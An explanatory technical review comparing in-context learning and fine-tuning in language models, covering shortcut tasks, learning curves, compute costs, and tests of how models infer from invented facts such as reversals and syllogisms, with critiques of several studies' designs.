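*Deeper Insights Without Updates* did compare the two methods, on problems with a hidden shortcut. One task was arithmetic, with expressions like this:

$$(1+6)+(-3+3)\times(-1-3+9-5)=7$$

One factor in the product is always zero, so a model that notices this can ignore the product and add up the first bracket. The other tasks hid similar shortcuts in computer code, in lists of connected cities and in true-or-false logic. Seven models with up to 7 billion parameters either saw up to 32 solved examples in context or were fine-tuned on 1,600. These are the accuracies for Qwen1.5-7B, in percent:

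| Task | No examples | Fine-tuned | In context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 78.0 | 89.3 | 67.9 |
| Code | 57.6 | 72.0 | 86.8 |
| Connected cities | 48.0 | 78.8 | 98.0 |
| Logic | 71.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |

In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on code, cities and logic in all seven models. Fine-tuning did better on arithmetic in four of the seven, by 21 to 40 points, although the paper describes its advantage there as slight. The paper concludes that in-context learning captures hidden patterns significantly better.

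The main objection, raised by Ghosh and colleagues, is that fine-tuning lasted only one epoch, which is 200 updates with 1,600 examples in batches of eight. The paper's defence is that loss and accuracy levelled off after about 100 updates in Qwen1.5-1.8B. But the learning rate was falling for most of the run, which tends to flatten the curve whether or not there is more to learn. Fine-tuning also lowered Qwen1.5-7B's logic score from 71.9 percent to 41.7 percent, which is worse than guessing on questions with two possible answers. A model that had only failed to learn the shortcut should have stayed near its starting score, so something probably went wrong in training.

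The same problem affects the paper's out-of-distribution test, which used problems outside the range of the training examples. The fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 0.1 percent on true-or-false logic. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so the model had probably stopped writing "True" or "False". In-context learning scored 24.7 percent, also below chance.

A better test of whether a model uses the shortcut is to remove it, for example by making the zero bracket equal 1. A model that ignores the product will then give the wrong answer. In the paper, prompted models did better on such items. This is evidence that they had not come to depend on the shortcut, although the comparison still involves the same briefly trained models.

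### The same accuracy with different biases

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a more closely matched experiment. Each item was a pair of whole numbers below 100, labelled "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs were plotted on a square grid, a straight line separated the two labels, and the researchers could set its angle. Llama3-8B received the same examples in the same order in context and in fine-tuning, up to 200 per label. With only 10,000 possible pairs, the researchers could test the model on every one and map its answers.

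Accuracy was similar for both methods, but their patterns of answers differed. With few examples in context, the model tended to extend a label along a whole row or column, to other pairs containing a number it had already seen. This closely resembles exemplar-based generalization. The prompted model also favoured a diagonal boundary, which separates pairs by which number is larger. When the true boundary was at 30 degrees, its answers implied a steeper one, and when it was at 60 degrees, they implied a shallower one. Fine-tuning also worked best when the boundary was horizontal, vertical or diagonal, but it favoured the diagonal less strongly.

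The order of the labels could override the numbers. When the examples in the context strictly alternated between "Baz" and "Rud", the model continued the alternation and gave every test pair the same label, even pairs that the context had labelled the other way. A pattern that repeated every eight labels had little or no effect. When balancing a prompt with two labels, it is therefore safer to shuffle them than to alternate them.

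Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's activations for different pairs. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers fell into two opposite groups, one for each label, and much of the information about the specific numbers was gone. With in-context learning, the activations stayed more varied. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter reduced this collapse but did not remove it. The researchers suggest that the collapse may explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalizes less well, but note that their evidence is only correlational. It can't have reduced accuracy much in their own task, since fine-tuning was about as accurate as in-context learning.

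### Rare categories

The preference for comparing numbers presumably comes from pretraining. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, argue that such expectations can be too strong for context to change. They asked two models with 7 billion parameters to generate realistic credit card records. The real data contain 494 occupations, the commonest of which makes up 0.75 percent of records, and 0.58 percent of the transactions are fraudulent. They compared real and generated frequencies, $P$ and $Q$, by total variation distance:

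$$\text{TVD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 if the frequencies match and 1 if they have nothing in common. For occupations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.00 with no examples and 0.98 with ten records in its context. With a low-rank adapter trained on a tenth of the data, it scored 0.16. With records in context, neither model produced any fraudulent transactions in 10,000, while Qwen with the adapter produced 12, compared with the 58 expected at the real rate.

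The experiment by Pelusi and colleagues can't support their conclusion that only a change to the weights can close this gap, because the adapter had far more data than the prompt contained. Ten records contain at most ten occupations, which together cover no more than 7.5 percent of the real data. A model that used only those occupations could not get below a distance of 0.925, however well it learned from its context. Ten randomly chosen records would include a fraudulent one only about 6 percent of the time. A matched comparison would train the adapter on the same ten records, or put hundreds of records in the context.

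One result even counts against the idea that Qwen keeps to its earlier expectations. Ten records give a fair amount of information about the share of men and women, and these examples did change Qwen's output, but they made it worse, raising the distance from 0.13 to 0.44.

Other experiments also suggest that context can change a model's existing expectations. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models start with biased expectations about coins but revise them roughly as probability theory requires when the context contains more flips. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews were marked negative. Small models kept using the labels' ordinary meanings, while large ones often followed the examples.

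The adapter also did not work reliably with every model. Mistral-7B generated invalid records 41 percent of the time after training on a tenth of the data, and it produced no valid records in 1,000 attempts after training on half of the data.

### When the two methods disagree

Suppose the tester with the film reviews collects 50 short positive reviews and 50 long negative ones. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, score a model $f$ on such items by how often it agrees with each candidate rule $h$:

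$$h\text{-accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=h(x)]$$

$D$ is the set of test items. If the prompted model agrees with the opinion rule on 85 of the 100 reviews and the fine-tuned model on 20, the fine-tuned model agrees with the length rule on the other 80. A score near 50 would be harder to interpret, because the model could be guessing, using exemplar-based generalization or following a rule nobody has thought of.

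The tester should conclude that the examples left the intended rule ambiguous and that the two methods resolved the ambiguity differently. This doesn't show that in-context learning generalizes better, because it happened to favour the rule the tester wanted and might not with another pair of rules. In Si and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 had a strong bias towards using opinion rather than length or punctuation, which would help someone sorting reviews by opinion but hinder someone sorting them by punctuation.

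The next step is to add some short positive and long negative reviews to the examples, give both methods the enlarged set, and test again on different reviews. The added reviews may not be enough for in-context learning. Si and colleagues tried to steer an instruction-tuned GPT-3 towards features it tended to ignore. It initially followed those features on 30.5 percent of test items, and examples that ruled out its preferred feature raised this to 51.6 percent. Naming the labels after the intended feature ("short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1) did slightly better, at 54.9 percent, and adding an explanation to each example raised it to 64.3 percent. If the prompt includes such help, the fine-tuning examples should include it too, so that the comparison stays matched.

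If the fine-tuned model still relies on review length after all this, the tester should try more epochs and other learning rates before blaming the method. The tester can also run both models on unlabelled reviews. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong, so those reviews are good ones to label next.

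## How many examples each method needs and what it costs

Labelling more reviews takes time, so the tester will want to know how much they would improve each method's accuracy. A *learning curve* plots accuracy on a fixed test set against the number of distinct labelled examples, $k$. If the tester plots a curve for each method on the same axes, they can see which method is more accurate at a given $k$ and whether more labels are likely to change that.

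### Drawing and reading the curves

The tester increases the number of reviews by a constant factor, for example by doubling it from 4 to 512, and spaces these sizes evenly along the horizontal axis. Both methods get the same reviews at each size. The tester should repeat the test at each size with several random draws, because a set of four reviews can be unusually helpful or misleading. Each review counts as one example, no matter how many epochs fine-tuning runs.

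The vertical distance between the curves is the difference in accuracy for a given number of labels. The horizontal distance is how many more labels one method needs to match the other's accuracy, which is often more useful to know when labels are expensive. The in-context curve ends where the examples no longer fit in the context or the computer's memory. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B ran out of memory at 1,024 examples.

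Fine-tuning can also use labels that the horizontal axis doesn't count. If the tester chooses the learning rate with 200 extra reviews, the point at $k = 8$ depends on 208 labeled reviews. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, avoid needing extra labels by testing the model on each example before training on it, then keeping the settings with the best total score. On 23 reasoning tasks, mostly with 150 examples each, choosing settings for each task this way gave a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model 69.7 percent accuracy, compared with 60.2 percent for the best single setting for all tasks.

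### Derivatoids

Lampinen and colleagues, whose main experiments concern new facts, also plotted learning curves for a made-up procedure. A "derivatoid" transforms a mathematical expression, much as differentiation does, but its rules could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In the table, $du$ and $dv$ are the derivatoids of $u$ and $v$.

| Expression | Derivatoid |
|---|---|
| $b^x$ | $x^b$ |
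| $c\,x^e$ (each term of a polynomial) | $(c+e)\,x^{e+2}$ |
| $\log_b(x)$ | $\log_b(\log_b(x))$ |
| sin, cos, tan | meep, morp, moop |
| $u + v$ | $du - dv$ |
| $u \times v$ | $v \times u + du \times dv$ |
| $u(v)$ | $du \times dv \times dv(u)$ |

Take $3x^2 \times \sin(x)$. The derivatoid of $3x^2$ is $(3+2)x^{2+2}$, or $5x^4$, and that of $\sin(x)$ is $\text{meep}(x)$. The rule for products then gives

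$$3x^2 \times \sin(x) \;\to\; \sin(x) \times 3x^2 + 5x^4 \times \text{meep}(x)$$

The learning curves used only products. The examples covered some combinations, such as exponentials multiplied by polynomials, and the test used other combinations of the same parts. In-context learning was generally ahead with few examples, but its curve stayed almost flat as $k$ grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

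The flat curve is odd, because nobody could guess that "cos" becomes "morp" without seeing an example. The scoring may partly explain this. Lampinen and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for words that appear in the same order as in the correct answer. Half of every correct answer repeats the question's two factors in reverse order, so a model can earn a good deal of credit after learning only the layout. Fine-tuning also benefited from examples that $k$ doesn't count, because its learning rate and checkpoint were chosen using a separate set of derivatoid examples. Lampinen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

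### Where the curves cross

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022), an influential early comparison, favoured fine-tuning even with 20 to 70 examples. Liu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. T0 then reached 72.4 percent accuracy on nine datasets, while GPT-3, which is 16 times larger, reached 66.6 percent with the examples in its context. But T0 had already been trained on many other tasks and scored 66.9 percent with no examples. The added weights contributed the other 5.5 points, which made up nearly all of its lead over GPT-3. Liu and colleagues could not run a useful matched comparison on T0, because putting examples in its context lowered its accuracy.

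Context windows soon became long enough to hold whole training sets. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) gave versions of Llama-2-7B up to about 2,000 examples from five classification datasets. For the version with the longest context, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. In-context learning generally beat fine-tuning with low-rank adapters when there were few examples, and on most datasets the adapters never matched it. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than the context could hold. On the dataset with the most labels (151), neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat in-context learning with the same number of examples. The fine-tuned models had a new output layer for choosing among the labels, which may have needed extra data to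 train.

Bertsch and colleagues also split the examples into blocks and let the model relate each example only to others in its block while reading them. Blocks of about 50 examples were enough to recover 95 percent of the usual performance. They conclude that the model mostly looks up relevant examples when it gets a question, rather than building a general rule from the whole set. If so, extra examples help mainly by making a close match more likely.

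The crossing comes much earlier in Bornschein and colleagues' results on the 23 reasoning tasks. The table shows the Gemma-2 models' average accuracy in percent. The last column shows a mixed method, which trains the model with labelled examples already in its context.

| Examples | Model size | In context | Fine-tuned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 billion | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| 30 | 9 billion | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
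| 30 | 27 billion | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| about 150 | 2 billion | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| about 150 | 9 billion | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| about 150 | 27 billion | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

Between 30 and 150 examples, fine-tuning overtakes in-context learning at every model size, while in-context performance hardly changes. The crossover point also depends on the fine-tuning method. With a low-rank adapter, the 9-billion-parameter model was already ahead at 30 examples, scoring 59.1 percent. On some tasks, examples in context barely help. One task was to track whether the running total of a string of 20 binary digits was odd or even. The 27-billion-parameter model scored at most about 2 percent with 300 examples in context, while fine-tuning reached 100 percent with about 100 examples.

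The results are the opposite for translation into languages with little online text. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 3 27B to translate English into Efik, a Nigerian language, and scored its translations by overlap with a reference. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 19.8. A low-rank adapter trained on 1,012 sentence pairs raised this to 27.3, while 25 pairs in the context raised it to 28.4. A search program picked the most relevant 25 for each sentence from the same pool of 1,012, so the comparison doesn't show that 25 labelled pairs are worth more than 1,012, and both results belong at $k = 1{,}012$ on a learning curve. The adapter combined with 250 retrieved pairs scored highest, at 30.1.

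Adding more examples in context can also lower performance. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76 to 73 percent between 256 and 512 examples, according to *AdapShot*, and *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. Bertsch and colleagues found no significant decline on their datasets, so the effect isn't universal. Training can also change how much a model gains from more examples. On tabular data, *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports gains of 1.8 percent for o3-mini and 4.7 percent for GPT-5-mini between 8 and 512 examples, but over 15 percent for a model with extra pretraining on prompts of this kind.

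### What training and reading cost

To read one token, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training needs about six, because the computer must also work out how the loss depends on the activations and on the weights, at about two operations each. Suppose a model has $N$ weights and the examples contain $T$ tokens. Training for $E$ epochs and reading the examples again for each of $q$ queries then cost

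$$C_{\text{train}} = 6NTE \qquad\qquad C_{\text{read}} = 2NTq$$

Training for $E$ epochs takes as much computation as reading the examples in $q = 3E$ separate queries, so ten epochs are equivalent to 30 queries. For a model with 7 billion weights and 250 reviews of 100 tokens each, one reading takes $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations and ten epochs take $1.05 \times 10^{16}$. For thousands of queries, training takes less computation unless the model can reuse its work on the context.

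The number of epochs in this calculation should include failed attempts. Bornschein and colleagues tried three learning rates with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 15 epochs, a total of 99 epochs, which raises the break-even point to about 300 queries. A low-rank adapter lowers the break-even point because the computer can skip calculating gradients for the frozen weights. Training then takes closer to four operations per weight, and ten epochs take about as much compute as 20 readings.

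Liu and colleagues calculated that their fine-tuned model needed over 1,000 times less computation per query than GPT-3 with examples in its context. Much of this difference comes from the models rather than the methods. GPT-3 has 16 times as many weights as T0, the model they fine-tuned, and T0's design halves the work per token. Together these account for a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of 40 comes from the examples, which made each input about 4,100 tokens long instead of 103.

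*Caching* can remove most of that factor of 40. In current language models, the activations for a piece of text depend only on that text and what comes before it. If the examples always come first, the computer can process them once, store the results (called keys and values) and reuse them for every question. In the review example, reading the examples then takes $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations in total instead of for each query, which is a thirtieth of the operations needed for ten epochs of fine-tuning.

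Even with a cache, the model has to compare each new token with all the stored ones. With 25,000 tokens in the context of a model shaped like Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096, this takes about $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ operations per new token, compared with $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ for the weights, so the context nearly doubles the computation per token. The cache also takes up memory, which Liu and colleagues put at 144 gigabytes for GPT-3 with 32 examples of 512 tokens, storing each number in 32 bits.

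Caching works only if the examples stay the same, which rules out choosing new ones for each question. Bertsch and colleagues found that choosing examples for each question, known as retrieval, helps less as the context grows. On a set of banking questions, retrieval added 51.5 points with one example in the context and 4.9 points with 1,500. At their longest contexts, a fixed random set never scored more than 5 points below retrieval. They also point out that an organisation with many tasks may find it cheaper to run one general model with different prompts than a separate fine-tuned model for each task.

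### Counting the bits each method saves

Accuracy curves don't explain why one method is ahead. The formula that Chlon and Huang proved for the saving in bits, $\Gamma$, can help with this, and its proof is short. Let $Z$ be whatever a method keeps from the data, either the stored keys and values or the new weights. Let $P^*$ be the true probabilities, $p_0$ the original model's predictions and $p$ its predictions with $Z$. For any held-out text $Q$,

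$$\log_2\frac{p(Q\mid Z)}{p_0(Q)} = \log_2\frac{P^*(Q\mid Z)}{P^*(Q)} + \log_2\frac{P^*(Q)}{p_0(Q)} - \log_2\frac{P^*(Q\mid Z)}{p(Q\mid Z)}$$

The terms in $P^*$ cancel, so the two sides are equal. Averaging over the true distribution completes the proof:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = I(Q;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*_{Q\mid Z} \,\|\, p(\cdot\mid Z)\big)$$

The terms on the right are the stored information, the gain from correcting the model's baseline probabilities, and the loss from information the model doesn't use. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but the original model gives "positive" a probability of 0.75 for every review. Suppose also that $Z$ determines each new review's label, and that the model then gives the right label a probability of 0.9. For each review, the model has stored 1 bit, gains 0.21 bits by correcting its baseline probabilities,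 and loses 0.15 bits because it gives the right label a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. The total saving is 1.06 bits.

The decision rule follows from upper bounds on the first term. A context can't store more about $Q$ than its examples contain, and a fine-tuned model can't store more than the full dataset contains or its trainable weights can hold. If one method's measured gain exceeds the other's upper bound plus the correction term, it must be the better method on average for that distribution of tasks. The result holds against every method subject to that bound, including untested ones.

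Using the rule requires knowing exactly how much information the data contain, which is realistic only for artificial data. The ceiling on full fine-tuning is also far too high to be useful, since even GPT-2's 124 million weights, at 32 bits each, can hold about 4 billion bits. Chlon and Huang tested the rule on a transformer with 104,194 weights that had learned to solve regression problems. The rule decided 25 of 64 comparisons, all correctly. It certified in-context learning as better only against adapters limited to 2 or 4 bits, and could certify fine-tuning as better only when the examples did not fit in the context.

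The comparison of the two methods used only one language model, GPT-2, released in 2019. Because the information in ordinary text is unknown, the comparison relied on a sequential test that works like a series of bets. Each held-out query raises or lowers a stake according to which method predicted it better. If the favoured method is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 times its starting value is at most 1 in 40, so the tester can stop as soon as the stake reaches that level. Across 64,000 simulated runs, the test identified the better method 61,948 times and chose the worse one 4 times. In most of the remaining runs, it was inconclusive.

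One of the GPT-2 tasks was to continue a passage from a short extract. With a 512-token passage in context, the model needed 0.62 to 1.92 bits per token. After one epoch of training on the passage, it needed 5.44 to 6.64, and after four epochs, 2.91 to 4.46. Training gave better results than having the passage in context only after sixteen epochs, when the model needed 0.23 to 0.36 bits per token. Those sixteen epochs took about as much compute as reading the passage 48 times. This task measures recall, so it provides little evidence about what the model would infer with either method. A model this small may also use its context much less effectively than current models do.

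### Training with examples in the context

The mixed method in Bornschein and colleagues' table was the most accurate at every size. During training, each item comes with a few other labelled examples before it, and the model gets examples again when it answers. This requires both training and a longer prompt, but a smaller model can be enough. With about 150 examples, the 2-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 67.5 percent, more than the 27-billion-parameter model scored with in-context learning alone.

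Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that the choice of accompanying examples affects what the model learns. They tested four models on translation, database queries and converting sentences into formal commands. Models trained with random examples learned the task but largely stopped using their context. When a very similar example was available at test time, they did worse than models with ordinary fine-tuning. Bornschein and colleagues also used random examples, and their averages would not reveal this weakness.

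Training with the most similar examples caused the reverse problem. In most settings, these models performed worse when the context contained nothing close to the question, and they were more likely to copy an answer whether or not it was relevant. Malu and colleagues detected this copying by shuffling the answers in the context. A model that matches questions should then give the answer now attached to the most similar question, while one that copies blindly may give any of the others.

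Malu and colleagues' remedy mixes three kinds of training context: random examples, similar examples, and one similar example among random ones. They also add some paraphrases of the training item, with its correct answer. Models trained on this mixture did well whether or not the context contained a close match. Models trained without the paraphrases were less accurate on questions with very close matches. Malu and colleagues used at most five examples in a context and did not test classification, so someone sorting film reviews with hundreds of examples in the prompt would have to test the mixture first.

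## Testing what a model infers from new facts

More labelled film reviews can correct a model that has learned the wrong rule from earlier ones, but a single sentence can state a fact completely. Tests with new facts therefore measure which consequences the model can infer. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same invented facts in context and through fine-tuning. The model usually drew more correct conclusions when the facts were in context. Its lead was very large on one test and very small on another, partly because of how the tests work.

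### Inventing the facts

Lampinen and colleagues used four data sets of invented facts. The first, from Berglund and colleagues, has 3,600 training sentences about 90 fictitious celebrities. For 30 of them, the name always comes before the description. For another 30, the description always comes first, and for the last 30, both orders appear in separate sentences. In the test, the model must name people from the name-first group when given their descriptions.

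The second data set contains 100 comparisons between things with nonsense names, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each comparison appears in ten training examples, with different opening words such as "Did you know that". The model then has to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".

The third has 69 syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises to a conclusion. One training example states that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon. The test question mentions only yomp and troff, and the model has to pick the right statement about them from six: "all", "some" or "no", each in both directions. The expected answer is "All troff are yomp". ("Some troff are yomp" is also true if any troff exist, but it is a weaker conclusion.)

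The largest data set describes a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. Lampinen and colleagues took the hierarchy's structure from the real world, where dogs are mammals and share the properties of mammals. This structure preserves the way real facts tend to support one another. The researchers then replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with four- or five-letter nonsense words that sound like English. The 2,200 training documents are short articles loosely modeled on Wikipedia, along with some question-and-answer examples.

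The researchers first tested the original model without any of this material. It scored near chance on the celebrities, the comparisons and the syllogisms. A higher score would have suggested that its training data already contained the material or that the wording of the options gave the answers away.

### Supplying the facts both ways

Answering a question is harder for a model when its context contains all the training documents than when the one fact it needs comes just before the question, because the model has to find the relevant sentence among thousands.

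For fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues generally used 8 or 16 examples per update and 200 to 1,000 updates. The longest run would go through the celebrity sentences only four or five times, but each name-first fact has 30 wordings, so the model would still see it more than 130 times. The same run would go through the hierarchy documents about seven times. The researchers also tried splitting those documents into single sentences, but this lowered the scores of ordinary fine-tuning, so they rightly used whole documents for the comparison.

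### One question of each kind

The hierarchy has four kinds of test question. In the table, "gruds" means dogs, "abmes" means mammals and "rony" means warm-blooded. The reversal and syllogism examples come from the study, and the other two are made-up examples of the same type.

| Kind of question | What the training documents state | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Gruds are a type of abmes | Gruds are a kind of abmes |
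| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are rony |
| Held-out category | Brins are a type of abmes; abmes are rony | Brins are rony |

The syllogism and the held-out category look alike, but the documents contain much more about gruds than about brins. A model might connect gruds with being rony because gruds share many other properties with rony things. The documents state only one fact about brins, their parent category.

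Lampinen and colleagues also made the wrong answers hard to rule out. A wrong option might be "gruds are zept" when another statement in the data says that telk are zept. A model that had learned only which words tend to follow "are" would assign "zept" the same probability as "rony". As on the celebrity test, the prompt did not include the options.

### Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash

| Test | Score from guessing | Result |
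|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | 25% | Nearly perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | 50% | In-context learning ahead by a smaller margin |
| Simple syllogisms | 17% | Fine-tuning above chance, in-context learning much higher |
| Hierarchy: rephrasings | 25% | In-context learning somewhat higher |
| Hierarchy: reversals | 25% | Fine-tuning above chance, in-context learning clearly higher |
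| Hierarchy: syllogisms | 25% | In-context learning clearly higher |
| Hierarchy: held-out categories | 25% | Hard for both methods, in-context learning barely ahead |

The celebrities and the nonsense comparisons both test reversals of isolated facts, so it is surprising that the gaps differ so much. Part of the reason is that guessing already scores 50 percent when there are two options, which leaves less room for one method to outperform the other. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the nonsense words may also make the context harder to use.

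In the simple syllogisms, both premises are in the same training example, so having to connect separate documents doesn't explain why the fine-tuned model did worse. Lampinen and colleagues think that its above-chance score may come from word associations. If training links troff to glon and glon to yomp, always with "all", then "All troff are yomp" becomes more probable without any logical inference. Word associations don't work for most other forms of syllogism. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "Some troff are glon" imply only that some troff are yomp, but word associations do little to favor "some" over "all".

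On the hierarchy, in-context learning scored higher than fine-tuning even on rephrasings. The fine-tuned model therefore had trouble with some facts even in the direction it had learned them, which must explain part of its shortfall on reversals and syllogisms. It can't explain all of it, because the gaps there were larger. The error bars show how much scores varied between types of question, such as reversing a property and reversing a category, but not how much another fine-tuning run would have changed them. The smaller gaps are therefore less certain than the error bars might suggest.

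### Why fine-tuning did worse than guessing

On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model scored near zero, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always chose the names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. Training on the name-first group teaches a model to produce the description after the name. The names of the other 60 celebrities follow a description in at least some sentences, so the model learned to produce those names.

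This preference is enough to push the score almost to zero. Suppose that the three wrong names come at random from the other 89 celebrities. The chance that all three belong to the name-first group is

$$\frac{29}{89} \times \frac{28}{88} \times \frac{27}{87} \approx 0.03$$

In the other 97 percent of questions, at least one wrong option is a name the model has learned to produce, and the model picks one of those. If it guesses on the other 3 percent, it scores below 1 percent overall.

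About a quarter of the gap on this test therefore comes from a preference for certain names rather than from an inability to reverse facts. The preference could also hide a weak ability to reverse, because fine-tuning might have made the correct name slightly more probable, but not enough to overtake the names the model had practised. In their later experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Chaudhry and colleagues addressed the preference by also training the model to produce random names from the whole set. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed on the reversals, so the preference is not the main reason.

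Berglund and colleagues may have found a slight form of the same preference. They compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong one in 12 fine-tuned GPT-3 models and found no significant difference in any of them. But in 11 of the 12, the correct name was less probable on average. The models all learned the same facts, so this is weaker evidence than 11 independent results would be.

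This problem can affect any evaluation that scores a fine-tuned model by comparing fixed answers. One safeguard is to correct for answers that are likely regardless of the question, as Qian and colleagues describe. Another is to make sure the right and wrong answers appeared equally often in the text the model was trained to produce.

### Reversals that other facts support

Fine-tuning scored above chance on the hierarchy's reversals, which seems to contradict the celebrity result. Lampinen and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose the training data state that birds include eagles, and the test asks what eagles are. If another document mentions that eagles have wings, the model can infer from the wings that eagles are birds, without reversing the original statement. The inference isn't logically valid, because bats have wings too, but it is often enough to pick the right answer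 from four options. The celebrity facts have no such connections, so the model can get the name only by reversing the fact it was trained on.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this explanation in *Latent learning*. They built a larger hierarchy with 1,100 categories, trained small transformers on it from scratch and raised the number of options from 4 to 64. In one version, associations could strongly hint at the answer. In the other, all the options came from the same branch of the hierarchy, so they shared many properties. For example, an association between eagles and wings helps a model rule out furniture, but hardly helps it choose between two kinds of bird.

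When strong hints were available, the models did fairly well on reversals using only their weights. Scores fell when the options came from the same branch, and the benefit of having a relevant training document in context became clearer, though it was still limited. These models had no pretraining, so they may not behave exactly as a fine-tuned Gemini would. But the experiment shows that a model can pass a reversal test by association, even when the wrong answers have familiar wording.

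The format of the test probably matters as well. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used reversal tests based on the same celebrities, nonsense comparisons and hierarchy. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model with public weights, and counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the right word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored near zero. Association may be enough for a model to pick the right answer from four options but not to produce it.

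### Other model families

The main results come from a single model family. Lampinen and colleagues argue that they should extend to others, since earlier studies had found that several models failed at reversals after fine-tuning but succeeded in context. Newer evidence supports this for fine-tuning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models recalled at least 97 percent of the facts but correctly answered at most 18 percent of the questions that required chaining two facts together.

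*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) also tested facts in the prompt, using Qwen3 models. One of the invented facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The original model answered 4 percent of the questions correctly without the facts and 91 percent with the relevant fact in its prompt. The 91 percent is generous because the graders also accepted answers that only stated the fact. For example, a model asked whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen could get credit for repeating the melting point without concluding that the vessel would melt.

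After fine-tuning on repeated statements of a fact, accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower when the graders required the conclusion itself, but only 3 to 4 points lower after fine-tuning on 24 varied examples of the fact. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore do much better or worse depending on how the training data present the facts. The difference will probably be in the same direction for other model families as for Gemini, but there is little reason to expect it to be the same size.

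### Nonsense words

Nonsense words ensure that the facts aren't in the pretraining data, but they also seem to make long contexts harder for a model to use. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense names and again put the whole data set in the context, the model did significantly worse than with ordinary names. They suggest that a model needs some idea of what a word is likely to mean to use it well in a long context.

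In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in models with public weights, which had trouble using new meanings defined in their context even when their activations contained those meanings. On one of the tasks, the best commercial reasoning models were also unreliable.

With ordinary words, in-context learning would therefore probably have had a larger lead on the comparisons and the hierarchy. Fine-tuning may also have had an advantage there, because it repeats the nonsense words until they are familiar. The celebrity test is more realistic in this respect for many practical purposes. But part numbers and internal code names are more like the nonsense words, so people working with them should expect in-context learning to help less.

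### An eighth of the documents

For the largest data sets, Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the context. Many facts appeared in more than one document, and the researchers found that longer contexts caused interference. For the hierarchy, the context held 275 of the 2,200 documents, while fine-tuning used all of them.

The effect on the scores depends on how often the documents repeat each fact. If ten documents state a fact, at least one will be in the sample about three-quarters of the time. With five documents, this falls to about half, and a syllogism needs two facts to be in the sample. Missing facts would lower the in-context scores, while the shorter context would raise them. In-context learning still scored higher than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms, so the missing documents are not a reason to doubt its lead on those tests.

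There is reason to be careful about the results for held-out categories, because every answer depends on one fact about the category. If only one document states that brins are abmes, that document will be missing from the context seven times out of eight, and no model could then infer that brins are rony. The small gain from in-context learning on these questions may partly reflect missing facts. One could check this by repeating the test with contexts that always include the documents needed for the answer.

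### A smaller model

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the hierarchy test on Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model in the same family. In-context learning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some kinds of question, including syllogisms. They attribute the change to small models being poor at in-context learning, which fits the earlier results for OPT. At both sizes, fine-tuning improved when inferences drawn in context were added to the training data.

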